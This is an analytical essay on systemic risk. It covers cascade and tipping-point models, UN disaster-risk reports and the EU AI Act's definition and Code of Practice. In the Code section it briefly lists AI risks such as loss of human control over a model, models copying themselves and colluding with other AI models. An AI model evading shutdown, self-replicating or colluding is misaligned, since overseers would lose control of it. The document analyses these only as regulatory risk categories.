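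Lucas and colleagues describe a more realistic cascade, in a model of Italy's 380-kilovolt electricity grid by the engineers Enrico Zio and Giovanni Sansavini. Each component of the grid has a maximum load. The model adds extra load to every component, and any component that exceeds its maximum fails and passes load to the others. A cascade becomes more likely as the total load rises, and a blackout tends to come suddenly.

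In such a grid, R changes as a cascade spreads, unlike in the simple model. Each failure puts more strain on the parts that still work, so R could start below 1 and rise above it. The layout of the network also matters. In a study of the Swiss high-voltage grid (161 nodes and 219 lines), analysts assumed the same failure rate for every kilometre of line and could still identify the most vulnerable lines.

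### A tipping point in numbers

A second illustrative model describes slow pressure. Let x be the condition of a system, with higher values being better, and let r be an outside influence that does harm when it is negative. The condition changes at the speed

dx/dt = r + x − x³.

The system is at rest when the right-hand side is zero, which for r = 0 happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, so the system returns to them after a small disturbance. The state at 0 is unstable and forms the boundary between them. The IRGC illustrates this with a ball that can rest in either of two hollows separated by a ridge.

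Suppose the system starts in the good state, at x = 1, and r slowly falls from 0. At r = −0.3, x is 0.79, and at r = −0.38 it is 0.63. The good state disappears when r passes about −0.385, because x − x³ peaks at 0.385 (at x = 0.577). Below that value of r, x − x³ + r can no longer be zero near the good state. At r = −0.39 the system drops to the only stable state left, at x = −1.16. The first 0.38 fall in r lowered x by only 0.37, but the next 0.01 lowered it by 1.79.

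Removing the pressure does not undo the damage. When r returns to 0, x rises only to −1, because that state is stable too. The system recovers its good state only after r passes +0.385. Scientists call this hysteresis, meaning that the system returns by a different path from the one it left by.

Slow pressure also makes the system more vulnerable to sudden shocks. At r = 0, a shock has to lower x by more than 1 to push it over the boundary. At r = −0.3, the boundary has moved up to 0.34, so a shock of about 0.45 is enough. An investigator who looked only at the final shock would miss the slow pressure that allowed a smaller shock to tip the system.

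The model also illustrates why people might not learn in time. According to the IRGC, people tend to learn by trial and error, but in a system with a tipping point the results look acceptable until the threshold is near, and by then the lesson may come too late or after too much damage. There may still be a warning, because the model recovers from small disturbances much more slowly near the threshold. At r = −0.38, it recovers only about a tenth as fast as at r = 0. Lucas and colleagues similarly advise analysts to look for irregularities in a system's data over time that may indicate instability.

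The IRGC uses the Aral Sea, in Central Asia, as an example of irreversible change. Once one of the four largest lakes in the world, it shrank from the 1960s because irrigation projects diverted its two main rivers to cotton and wheat fields. By 2007 it was 10 per cent of its original size, and by 2014 its eastern basin was completely dry. The exposed lake bed became a salt desert contaminated with pesticides and toxic waste, and poisonous dust storms harmed people's health across the region. The IRGC concludes that the lake could not return to its original state even after the cause was gone, because it had crossed a threshold.

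The damage is beyond doubt, but the case study is weaker evidence for a threshold. To show hysteresis, the IRGC would need evidence that the lake stayed small even after the rivers' flow into it returned to pre-1960 levels, but it gives no figures for their later flow. If farmers still take most of the water, the lake will stay small with or without a tipping point. The smaller northern part has partly refilled since Kazakhstan completed a dam there in 2005. The loss of species or fishing communities may be irreversible, unlike the loss of water.

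### From small models to real systems

Lucas and colleagues begin their survey of models with the logistic map, a simple rule that scientists use to describe populations, among other things. In its usual form, next year's population is a × x × (1 − x), where x is this year's population as a share of the maximum and a is the growth rate. At a = 2.5, the population settles at 0.6. At 3.2, it alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. At 3.9, it never settles, and a tiny difference in the first year leads to a very different sequence later. As in the tipping model, a gradual change in one number produces a new kind of behaviour. Lucas and colleagues conclude that simple rules can produce complex behaviour.

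None of these equations includes people who make decisions. To model them, Lucas and colleagues recommend master equations, which describe how probabilities change over time. In a model of a divided society, for example, each citizen's probability of changing opinion depends on how many people already hold each opinion. The equation then gives the probability of each possible split in public opinion at a later date. It thus includes both chance and the influence of the whole on its parts. When the equation is too difficult to solve, researchers can simulate the individuals on a computer instead.

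Such models need data that researchers seldom have. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are assumptions for most social systems, so the models can explore scenarios but cannot predict what will happen. Renn and colleagues go further and consider detailed prediction impossible in principle, because chance decides the outcome at points of instability. Their position is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because a forecast of several possible futures is compatible with almost any event.

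The best response to the lack of data is Lucas and colleagues' argument that very different systems show the same basic patterns, which they call homomorphism. Many details of individual behaviour cancel out in large groups, so a crude model can capture how the whole behaves, and lessons from electricity grids may apply to banks. But some of the similarity comes from the method. A master equation has the same form in every application because the researcher puts everything specific to the case into the probabilities. Its success in chemistry, where scientists know how molecules interact, is limited evidence that it will work for voters.

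Measurement has advanced furthest in finance. *Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management* singles out DebtRank, a measure of how much of a financial network's value would be at risk if one institution got into trouble. Renn and colleagues also cite research showing that, in stress tests, a bank's position in the network matters at least as much as its size. Measurement is easier in finance because banks record what they owe one another in a common unit. No comparable records exist of how a drought affects food prices, migration and elections.

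Hochrainer-Stigler, Colon and colleagues (2019) stress in *Measuring, modeling, and managing systemic risk* that human behaviour is a further obstacle. People who see a cascade coming react to it. Depositors who expect a bank run hurry to withdraw their money and so raise R, while grid operators who cut off some customers in time can lower it. Because these reactions change R, it cannot be measured once and relied on.

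Its value also depends on what the analyst includes. *Mechanisms of Systematic Risk Production* points out that nobody can describe a system without simplifying it and selecting what to include. An analyst who counts only banks may find that one failure leads to two more. If the analyst also counts the firms that borrow from those banks, the same failure may lead to fifty. Both counts can be correct, but they would give regulators very different impressions of the danger.

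### Breadth and the choice of examples

Scholars have applied the dynamic account to a growing range of problems. Renn included corruption, unequal living conditions and loss of identity among the sources of global hazards. The IRGC's examples include the disruption of the taxi trade by companies such as Uber, which is serious for taxi drivers but hardly a catastrophe for society. In the 2022 special issue, an article on climate engineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, attributed the systemic character of the risk mainly to the debate about the technology, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability. Liu and Renn mention artificial intelligence as another field in which disruptions can cascade. They also acknowledge an "inflation of definitions" and cite critics who find the concept imprecise.

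Renn and colleagues had raised the same objection to others' definitions. They argued that Kaufman and Scott's definition, the breakdown of an entire system, would apply even to a lit match. They also criticised the International Monetary Fund and two other financial bodies for referring to "serious negative consequences" without explaining what counts as serious. Their own account uses the word "catastrophic", and they leave it to the people affected to decide what counts as catastrophic.

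Renn and colleagues argue in their defence that a concept does not need a sharp boundary. They start from clear cases, such as the financial crisis and climate change, and look for family resemblances, much as people can learn what a game is from chess and football without a definition that covers every game. This is a sensible way to begin research, but it is less helpful to an official who has to decide whether a particular case falls under a rule, because disputed cases usually resemble the clear examples only in part.

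Starting from examples has another drawback. Renn and colleagues describe the 2008 crisis as perfectly suited to explain every part of their concept, but they had used that crisis to develop the concept, so its fit does not confirm the concept. Renn's suggested link between the crisis and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa is more speculative. In this account, investors with few attractive alternatives speculated in food, which raised the price of rice and corn. Poor countries went further into debt to feed their people and stopped investing in health care, which left them unprepared for the virus. Renn says only that such a link cannot be ruled out, yet uses it to illustrate how impenetrable systemic risks are. Each of the five or six steps is plausible, but the account can easily be wrong about at least one of them.

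A stronger test would include systems that did not fail. Many banking systems have had high debt and close connections for years without collapsing, and many lakes have lost water without a sudden change of state. If the four properties were just as common in these systems as in the ones that failed, they would describe modern societies in general and be of little use for predicting disaster. The 2017 and 2018 articles do not make that comparison.

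## UN disaster-risk reports: vulnerability and cascades across sectors

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) traces systemic risk as much to the vulnerability of what a shock hits as to the shock itself. Its *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2019) includes the case of Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017 and caused the largest blackout in United States history. A major medical supplier in San Juan could not keep up production, hospitals around the world ran short of intravenous bags, and the cost of the bags rose by 600 per cent. Puerto Rico had underinvested in its electricity grid for decades, and the hospitals had come to depend on a supplier in the path of hurricanes. If either had been different, a storm of the same strength would have done much less harm to patients abroad.

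### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

UNDRR treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Exposure means the people and property in the path of a hazard such as a flood, and vulnerability means the conditions that make them prone to damage. The OECD had counted exposure as part of vulnerability.

The simplest way to combine hazard, exposure and vulnerability is to multiply them. Suppose that 1,000 houses worth €200,000 each stand on a flood plain, and that a flood comes once in 100 years on average and destroys 40 per cent of each house's value. The expected loss is 0.01 × €200 million × 0.4, or €800,000 a year. If the owners alter the houses so that a flood does half as much damage, the expected loss falls by €400,000 a year, even though floods are just as frequent. Florida has reduced storm damage in a similar way. According to UNDRR's *Our World at Risk* (2022),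 homes built to the stricter code that the state introduced in 2001 have suffered 53 per cent less damage on average in the storm season.

UNDRR insists that disasters are not natural, a point it repeats in *GAR19* (2019), a guide to that year's report. The hazard often is natural, but people decide where to build, how well to build, and who has to live in the most dangerous places.

Vulnerability varies with a person's age, gender, income, disability and access to social protection. It also differs between countries. UNDRR found that losses relative to national income tend to be highest in the countries least able to prepare. Death counts are weaker evidence of this difference. UNDRR calculated in 2019 that low- and middle-income countries had suffered 92 per cent of the deaths in internationally reported natural disasters since 1990, but these countries also have roughly five-sixths of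 the world's population.

One disaster can also make people more vulnerable to the next. UNDRR's *Systemic risks, the Sendai Framework and the 2030 Agenda* describes a survey of small firms in the Philippines, where most owners had recovered from disasters by working longer and harder, often with the help of informal loans. They were therefore deeper in debt when each new disaster struck. Renn and his colleagues described a similar slow build-up of private debt, on a much larger scale, before the 2008 crisis.

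### Why separate hazards do not add up

Earlier editions of the Global Assessment Report presented a country's risk through measures such as the multi-hazard average annual loss, which adds up the expected damage from earthquakes, floods, storms and other hazards. In 2019 UNDRR called such measures impressive but conceded that in practice they do not show a community how to reduce its risk.

UNDRR's task grew in 2015, when the UN's member states adopted the Sendai Framework, a disaster-risk agreement that runs until 2030 and covers epidemics, industrial accidents and other man-made hazards as well as natural ones. Scientists have a good idea of how often earthquakes recur. Floods are harder to predict because they have more causes, and droughts and insect plagues are harder still. Once the list included epidemics and industrial accidents, UNDRR considered the old risk calculations untenable.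 Those calculations had also mostly measured damage to buildings, which left out deaths, illness and lost livelihoods.

Adding up separate hazards also misses the connections between them. UNDRR compares the traditional view of risk to seeing the Himalayas from above the clouds, where the peaks look like separate mountains. In Central and Eastern Europe, for example, peak river flows tend to rise together because the same atmospheric patterns affect several basins, so an insurer cannot treat the basins as independent.

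UNDRR's PreventionWeb site distinguishes cascades from compound risks, where two independent hazards coincide. The climate scientist Mark Howden cites Australia's bushfires as an example of a cascade. The fires cut off the electricity, which stopped the banks, the petrol supply and the mobile phone network. People who still had petrol did not know where to drive because they could not find out where the fires were. A cyclone that strikes during a pandemic, when lockdowns hamper the usual evacuations and repairs, is an example of a compound risk.

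The distinction is less clear in practice. In Texas in February 2021, the same cold spell increased demand for heating and stopped power equipment that its owners had not prepared for winter, so the rise in demand and the loss of supply coincided but were not independent. The power failures then disrupted water and food supplies and health services, and more than 260 people died.

In 2019 UNDRR proposed that a systemic risk is one embedded in a system that is "not itself considered to be a risk". Under this definition, people do not generally track or manage the risk, but it could harm the system's overall performance if conditions changed. The definition fits cases such as Puerto Rico, where the harm came as a surprise. Taken literally, however, it would exclude any risk that authorities take seriously, such as the risk from connections between banks, which regulators have watched closely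 since 2008.

### Tracing the consequences of a shock

UNDRR reports that early-warning systems in place before the 2008 financial crisis put the probability of a crisis in the United States in 2007 at between 0.6 and 1 per cent. An estimate that low gave nobody a reason to act, although one crisis does not prove it wrong.

By 2022 UNDRR had largely given up on predicting triggers and instead asked what would follow from them, such as whether Bank B could still pay Bank C a week after Bank A failed. Analysts answer such questions with network models, much like the one of Italy's electricity grid. In one project, researchers modelled the electricity network of England and Wales together with the hospitals and other services that need its power. They found the weak points, which helped planners set priorities for spending on flood defences without knowing when the next flood would come.

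The cost of cascades is much harder to establish. UNDRR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction (GAR) 2025* (2025) estimates the direct cost of disasters at about $202 billion a year, and the full cost at more than $2.3 trillion once cascading effects and damage to ecosystems are included. More than nine-tenths of the total depends on how analysts count indirect harm and value damage to ecosystems, so it would be unwise to treat the total as a measurement like an insurer's record of damaged buildings.

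### From efficient farming to price spikes

Food is UNDRR's fullest example of how people can make a system more vulnerable while improving it. Countries that want efficiency and cheaper food come to rely on trade to fill gaps in their own production and absorb their surpluses. UNDRR argues that this leaves agriculture with smaller margins against the unexpected. Grain stocks are one such margin, but this spare capacity is tempting to cut because a country can buy grain on the world market when its harvest fails.

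UNDRR accepts that trade makes countries more resilient to small shocks, since good harvests elsewhere can make up for a drought in one breadbasket, a region that grows much of the world's grain. The danger is that several breadbaskets fail in the same year.

In a made-up example of how stocks and shared weather interact, two regions supply a group of importing countries. Each region has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a bad harvest, which reduces its output by 20 million tonnes. The importers begin every year with 20 million tonnes in store, so one bad harvest empties the stores but causes no shortage. A shortage requires bad harvests in both regions in the same year, which happens on average once in 100 years if the regions are independent. If they share weather patterns, so that a bad harvest in one raises the chance in the other to 4 in 10, a shortage happens on average once in 25 years.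 As with the houses that shared a hidden flaw, the average loss is the same in both cases, at 4 million tonnes a year.

If the importers halve their stocks to save money, a single bad harvest is enough to cause a shortage. With shared weather, the chance of at least one bad harvest is 16 per cent a year, or about once in six years. A shortage is therefore four times as likely as before, although the climate has not changed.

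Even a small food shortage can raise prices steeply, because people do not eat much less bread when it becomes more expensive. UNDRR attributes the sharp rise in food prices in 2007 and 2008 to severe drought and heat, and says that energy shocks, growing demand for energy, exchange-rate movements, and expansionary fiscal and monetary policy amplified their effect. US support for ethanol, a fuel made largely from maize, had also tied food prices more closely to the oil market. Grain prices jumped again in 2010, when Russia banned wheat exports after a drought, and in 2012, when drought hit the US maize crop.

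Export bans protect supplies in one country but cause shortages in others. Like Russia, India banned wheat exports in 2022, after early heatwaves cut its yields by 10 to 15 per cent and while the war in Ukraine was disrupting Black Sea shipments. The ban helped to protect Indian consumers, but it took grain off the world market when importers most needed it.

UNDRR states that economic forces amplified the harvest losses of 2007 and 2008, but it does not estimate how much each contributed. It is less sure of other links in this chain, saying only that crop failure in one breadbasket "might" affect world markets, and that a food disaster "can" inflame local conflicts or lead people to overexploit ecosystems. Smaller grain reserves very probably make price spikes worse, because prices have to adjust more when there is less stored grain to cover a shortfall. Nobody can yet say how much worse.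 UNDRR acknowledged in 2022 that it was impossible to stress-test the whole food system without more detailed data on how farmers manage their crops and how much they produce.

Some of the evidence for more distant effects is weaker still. UNDRR cites research that violence against women increases after disasters, and supports it with a chart in which the number of people affected by disasters correlates with the number of homicides of women. The chart appears to compare national totals, and countries with large populations would tend to have high totals of both, whether or not disasters lead to homicides.

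Artificial intelligence is a minor part of this account. In 2019, UNDRR listed large farms' growing reliance on smart technology with AI, such as robotic milking machines, among the features that could expose the American food supply to cyberattack. It also hoped that AI would help people detect the early signs of a systemic failure.

### Why people underrate distant causes

A shopper who pays more for bread may not see the causes, such as a drought on another continent or grain stocks that traders or governments ran down years earlier. Many countries likewise suffered economically from COVID-19 months before they recorded their first case.

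UNDRR attributes the neglect of systemic risks partly to mental shortcuts. People look for a simple link between cause and effect, which works for a kitchen fire but not for harm that has many causes and arrives by several routes. They also judge danger by experience, so they may overreact to a flood they remember and ignore a chain of events that has never happened to them. UNDRR described identifying who caused a systemic failure, and who is liable for it, as almost intractable. This probably adds to the neglect, because it is hard to organise a protest when no one in particular can be held responsible.

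The way experts present a risk can affect how decision makers respond to it. In studies that UNDRR cites, decision makers were more willing to consider protective measures when told that a destructive disaster had a greater than 1 in 5 chance of happening within 25 years than when told that it had a 1 in 100 chance each year. Both statements describe the same risk, since a 1 in 100 chance each year amounts to about a 22% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22).

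These studies concern the chance of a single disaster, so they are only indirect evidence about cascades. Regulators, like the public, can misjudge risk. In UNDRR's other example, Iceland's short-sighted regulators let risk build up until the banking system collapsed. Ordinary depositors had little chance of seeing a danger that the regulators had missed. A diagram of the causes includes national pride, an uncritical press and the habit of discrediting foreign critics.

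### One concept for every scale

UNDRR, the International Science Council and Risk KAN, a research network on emergent risks and extreme events, tried to establish what different fields mean by systemic risk. *ISC-UNDRR-RISK KAN Briefing note on systemic risk* (Sillmann, Christensen and colleagues, 2022) drew on an expert workshop, a literature review and expert elicitation, the systematic collection of specialists' judgements. These methods are well suited to finding out how experts use a term, but not to testing it against systems that did not fail.

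Sillmann and colleagues outline key attributes of systemic risk rather than prescribe a single definition. They associate it with impacts that cascade within and between systems through the movement of people, goods, money and information. These impacts can lead to a system's collapse, over short or long periods, and existing vulnerabilities amplify the harm. Jana Sillmann, who led the work, said in an International Science Council statement that the concept of systemic risk differs from conventional approaches to risk in its emphasis on interconnection and on risks that cross political borders.

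This was a change from 2019, when UNDRR had a separate term, "network hyper-risk", for danger that cascades across several systems. It also brought the UN's usage closer to Renn's. Pia-Johanna Schweizer, one of Renn's co-authors in 2020, also worked on the Briefing Note, and *Governance of systemic risks for disaster prevention and mitigation* (Schweizer, 2019) had already applied the IRGC's framework to natural hazards for UNDRR. The two traditions therefore did not reach their agreement independently.

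In the UN reports, a systemic risk can exist within a city or a small country as well as across continents, whereas Renn at first required it to be global. In Lagos, builders replaced mangroves and swamps that had absorbed coastal floods, and slums grew up on sand infill too weak to support solid buildings. On the Caribbean island of Saint Lucia, 57 per cent of the freight capacity lay in the path of landslides, floods or storm surges, according to a model. Losing that capacity would have little effect on the rest of the world, but it could disrupt industries that employ more than a quarter of the island's workforce and reduce supplies of food, medicine and fuel.

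A concept that covers every scale and so many attributes may be too broad. UNDRR's PreventionWeb site includes among its examples the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021, with losses of up to $9 billion a day. (The widely quoted estimate of about that size was for the value of the goods held up, most of which arrived late.) The effects crossed borders and sectors, but world trade recovered quite quickly. The accident therefore arguably doesn't meet UNDRR's own 2019 description, which said that a systemic risk, when it materialises, leads by definition to a breakdown or at least a major dysfunction of the whole system.

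Sillmann and colleagues accepted this breadth because they wanted to find what the terms and perspectives of different fields have in common. They also argued that no single streamlined approach could capture such complex and uncertain risks, and recommended a "toolbox" of methods that people revise as they learn. Climate scientists, health officials and bank supervisors can then work together without first agreeing on a definition, but disputed cases remain as hard to settle as under Renn's family resemblances.

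The reports' main practical advice, to reduce vulnerability, depends less on where the boundary of systemic risk lies. A stronger electricity grid is worth having whether or not a blackout counts as systemic. But the export bans show that the boundary still matters, because a government that looks only at its own country's vulnerability may reduce it in a way that makes other countries more vulnerable.

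## What the Act and its Code kept, dropped and added

The AI Act attaches legal duties to systemic risk, so its drafters had to define it more precisely than the UN reports had. They kept the concern with large-scale harm and harm that spreads, but made the capabilities of AI models the source of the risk. Their definition omits tipping points, irreversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected. In July 2025, the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* brought back irreversibility and vulnerability as factors for providers to consider.

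### Did the drafters borrow from the scholars?

The Act's definition of systemic risk took shape in a few weeks at the end of 2023. Neither the drafts from those weeks nor the recitals that explain the term cite the OECD's 2003 report, the IRGC, Renn or the UN's disaster-risk office as a source for the definition.

An early version of the Act's definition appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish presidency wrote on 28 November for the last round of negotiations. The note defined a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and could seriously harm "products, capital and services and the society as a whole". The first three items in that list resemble the goods, capital and services that move freely in the EU's single market. The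 definition did not require the harm to spread.

Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had almost the final wording. It required an impact on the internal market and harm that can spread across the value chain, and it included a draft of Recital 110. But it covered risks with an impact due to reach *and* with negative effects on health, safety and so on, whereas Article 3(65) requires reach *or* negative effects. The risk from a little-used model that could help a few people make a weapon would therefore have had trouble meeting the draft definition, but it can meet the final one.

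The drafters took one passage of the Act from the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 governments published on 30 October 2023. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, from weapons to models that copy themselves, and the list follows the G7's nearly item by item and often word for word. The draft of 6 December kept the G7's phrase "devote attention", which became "pay attention" in the final recital. The last item in both lists is the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction, which is the closest the Act comes to the scholars' idea of a cascade.

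The OECD had advised the G7 on this work, so some of its thinking may have reached the Act indirectly, but the text contains no evidence of that. When the Council announced the political deal in December 2023, it said the negotiators had aligned the definition of an "AI system" with the OECD's approach, but it did not credit the OECD or anyone else with the concept of systemic risk.

The other links are resemblances. The November draft's "serious negative impact" is close to the "serious negative consequences" in the founding regulation of the European Systemic Risk Board. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, compares the Act's definition with those of the OECD, Renn and finance, and discusses how the concept changed when it entered the Act. Such a comparison is useful, but it cannot show what the drafters had read. Finance is also not a safe guide to what EU lawmakers mean by "systemic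 risk". Palumbo, in *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, reports that EU judges rejected the analogy with finance when they interpreted the Digital Services Act in 2025.

The Code of Practice's vocabulary is closer to the scholars'. It refers to risks that cascade, are irreversible, or allow a small event to do disproportionate harm, all ideas found in the IRGC's guidelines. But Appendix 1, which explains how to recognise a systemic risk, gives only the Act and "international approaches" as its basis. The Code's drafters may have known the older literature or arrived at similar terms by thinking about similar dangers.

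### How the Code identifies a systemic risk

A provider that signs the Code of Practice first lists risks that could stem from its model. To do so, it considers the five kinds of harm in Article 3(65), from harm to public health to harm to society as a whole. Appendix 1 gives examples, including major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy, harm to non-human welfare and concentration of power. The provider then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

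The three essential characteristics all restate Article 3(65): the link to high-impact capabilities, the significant impact on the Union market, and the spread across the value chain.

Six other characteristics only contribute:

- The risk increases with the model's capabilities, or emerges only in the most capable models.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
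- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- The damage is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Speed, cascading, irreversibility and asymmetry are therefore all optional. The Code does not specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much weight each one has. A slow, reversible risk that triggers nothing else can still be systemic. The legal definition does require a link to high-impact capabilities, so it excludes any risk without one, including a fast and irreversible cascade.

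Appendix 1 also gives a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are model capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and ten are propensities, or tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. The remaining 13 concern how the provider releases the model and the context in which it operates, including its access to tools and its number of users.

Whatever this analysis finds, a signatory must also include four risks that the Code specifies in advance:

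- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.* The model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to develop a weapon.
- *Loss of control.* People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence.* The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
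- *Harmful manipulation.* The model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision makers.

All four listed risks appear in some form in Recital 110. The recital's other concerns, such as bias and loss of privacy, are not on the list, so a provider has to consider them only as part of the general analysis.

### Eight attributes compared

| Attribute | Older accounts | Article 3(65) | Recital 110 | The Code's chapter |
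|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Large for the society affected (OECD), catastrophic and at first global (Renn), or any scale from a city upwards (UN) | Significant impact on the Union market | A chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, field of activity or community | Essential, in the Act's words |
| Vital systems | The core of the OECD's definition | Not mentioned | Disruption of critical sectors and infrastructure | Among the examples, and part of cyber offence |
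| Interconnection | The main source of the risk | Only through the value chain | Effects of interaction and tool use | A possible source |
| Cascades across sectors | Central for Renn and the UN | Spread across the value chain | The chain reaction | Contributing |
| Nonlinearity and tipping points | Central for Renn | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Disproportionate harm contributes; no tipping points |
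| Irreversibility | A system may not return to its earlier state | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Contributing |
| Uncertainty | Part of the concept | Covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects | Covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects | Precaution where data are lacking |
| Vulnerability | Central for the UN | Not mentioned | Only weaknesses of the model | A possible source |

The OECD judged the scale of harm against the society that suffers it, while the Act judges it against the EU's market. The Polish floods of 1997, a major disaster by the OECD's measure, cost less than 0.02 per cent of what the whole EU now produces in a year. The Act gives no figure for a "significant" impact. Recital 110 suggests that the harm can be smaller than the word "Union" implies, since even the largest chain reaction it describes may affect only one city. This scale is closer to the UN's usage than to Renn's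 early requirement that systemic risks be global.

The Act also protects interests such as public health, whereas the OECD started from systems such as a network of hospitals. If a chatbot persuaded millions of people to stop taking their blood pressure tablets, public health would suffer even if every hospital stayed open. That would count as a negative effect under Article 3(65), although the risk would have to meet the other conditions to be systemic. Under the OECD's definition, its status as a systemic risk would depend on whether the extra patients overwhelmed the health service.

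Risk scholars treat interconnection as the feature that makes a risk systemic, whereas in Appendix 1 it is one possible source among many. The relevant entries include interactions with other AI models, a tendency to "collude" with them, and access to physical systems such as critical infrastructure. The Code also asks signatories to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, other software that the model may be integrated into. Carey notes that systemic risk in finance arises inside a network of institutions, while much of the risk from AI models arises from their interaction with society.

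The lawmakers included irreversibility and vulnerability in the Act's criteria for high-risk AI systems. Article 7 allows the Commission to add new uses to the high-risk list, but it must first consider how far people depend on the results, whether they are in a vulnerable position because of, for example, their age or economic circumstances, and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Annex XIII, which guides the Commission when it designates a model as having systemic risk, contains none of these criteria.

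The Code reintroduces both ideas in a broader form. Its entry on vulnerability refers to the "specific environment potentially affected by the model", such as a social or ecological environment. This is close to the UN's meaning because it concerns the place that suffers the harm. Two other entries use the word "vulnerability" about the model itself, which thieves might steal or users might strip of its safeguards.

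Uncertainty had a larger role in the November draft than in the final Act. The Council of the European Union had proposed defining a model with systemic risk partly as one whose outputs "may not be known and understood" at release. That would have made ignorance itself a reason for concern, much as Renn did. The final definition dropped the clause and refers to effects that are actual or reasonably foreseeable. Part of the idea remains in Recital 111, which states that people may understand a model's full capabilities only after it is in use.

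The Code of Practice goes further and recognises the precautionary principle, "particularly for systemic risks" that scientists cannot yet fully assess. To identify such risks, signatories are to extrapolate from how quickly people are adopting models and how research is developing. In cases of doubt, however, Appendix 1 is to be read in light of the Act's general definition of risk as the combination of probability and severity, a measure that risk scholars associate with conventional risk.

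### Spread along a value chain and contagion between systems

The Act refers to harm that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which means harm that passes from a supplier to those who use its product. This differs from the contagion that scholars describe, in which the failure of one organisation or system causes another to fail, whether or not they share a supplier.

Suppose a provider supplies a model to 20 software firms, each with 15 clients of its own. A flaw in the model that nobody removes reaches all 20 firms and all 300 clients. The clients need not deal with one another for this to happen, and an investigator could find them all from the firms' customer lists. The flaw is gone once the provider corrects the model and everyone installs the new version.

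Suppose one client is a bank, and the flaw stops its payments for a week. A builder who banks there cannot pay a supplier, and the supplier cannot pay its staff. None of them has used the model, so they aren't on any customer list, and correcting the model does not restore the missed wages. The number of victims depends on how the economy is connected. If all 300 clients fail, the simple cascade model gives an expected total of 600 failures when each failure causes 0.5 more on average, and 3,000 when each causes 0.9 more.

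The two paths often combine, as in the OECD's computer virus example. Article 3(65) requires only spread along the value chain. Recital 110 mentions chain reactions, and the Code lists chain reactions as a contributing characteristic, so a provider may consider both.

Some of the Code's specified risks are hard to place on either path. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen needs access to only one copy, and the contagion then passes from person to person rather than through firms that build on the model. Appendix 1 treats the risk as systemic without explaining how it spreads across the value chain. One possible explanation is that a dangerous capability carries over to every product built on the model, so the terrorist could have obtained the same help from any of them.

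### A computing threshold and a tipping point

Scholars and lawmakers both write about thresholds, but of different kinds. A tipping point is a property of the system, and people have to discover it. Lawmakers chose the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and can change it even if the models stay the same. It was 10^26 in the draft of 28 November 2023 and 10^25 by 6 December.

Crossing the two kinds of threshold also has different effects. In the illustrative model of a system under slow pressure, the good state disappeared when the outside influence shifted from −0.38 to −0.39. Two otherwise identical AI models whose developers used 0.99 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^25 operations would probably have almost the same abilities, but the Act presumes high-impact capabilities only for the second. The provider can try to rebut this legal presumption.

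Training a large model takes extensive planning, so according to Recital 112 a provider can know before training ends whether its model will cross the legal threshold. By contrast, people who manage a fishery or a banking system often learn where a tipping point was only after they have crossed it.

The lawmakers used the threshold only as a proxy for capability, so it does not represent a level of danger either. According to Recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, but the recital does not say whether they increase steadily or suddenly. The Code of Practice allows for sudden change when it says that a risk "may emerge at the frontier of model capabilities". That would be a nonlinear change in what a model can do, whereas Renn's tipping points concern the behaviour of the larger system in which people use it.

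### What the Act added

The largest addition is the idea that systemic risk comes from a component's capabilities. In the older accounts, an ordinary component can be dangerous because of its position. The transmission tower whose failure helped shut down Taiwan's chip factories in 1999 was no more advanced than other towers, but the factories depended on it. Under the Act, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also treats this link as a requirement.

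Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, points out that a provider can create systemic risk under the Act with only a small customer base. A model's capability can make up for a lack of users, as with the weapons risk in the Code, where one capable user may be enough.

A second addition is the requirement that the risk affect the Union market. None of the older definitions outside finance requires harm to a market, and most have no fixed territory. If a failed AI model closed the port of Saint Lucia, the island could lose its supplies of food and fuel. The UN would recognise this as a systemic risk, but the effect on the EU's market would be negligible. Within the EU, this requirement may exclude less than it appears to. Palumbo traces it to the treaty clause on the internal market that gave the EU the power to pass the Act,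 and argues that large harms to society may count because they affect the market indirectly.

The Act also added fundamental rights, which the OECD's 2003 report had not covered. Renn came closer by listing unequal living conditions among the sources of global hazards, but he did not treat rights as a separate category. Recital 110 refers to discrimination, the loss of privacy and threats to democratic values, and the Code adds freedom of expression and the protection of personal data.

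A model can harm people's rights on a large scale without causing any system to break down. If thousands of employers used a model that unfairly rejected applicants with foreign names, firms would still fill their vacancies and the labour market would not collapse. An analyst looking for a breakdown would find none, whereas the Act directs attention to the rejected applicants. The risk would be systemic under the Act only if it also met the condition on high-impact capabilities, which is doubtful because much simpler programs can discriminate in the same way.

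The list of protected interests appears to be limited to five, but Palumbo argues that the last one, "society as a whole", is so broad that it may leave the list open in practice.

### Two invented cases

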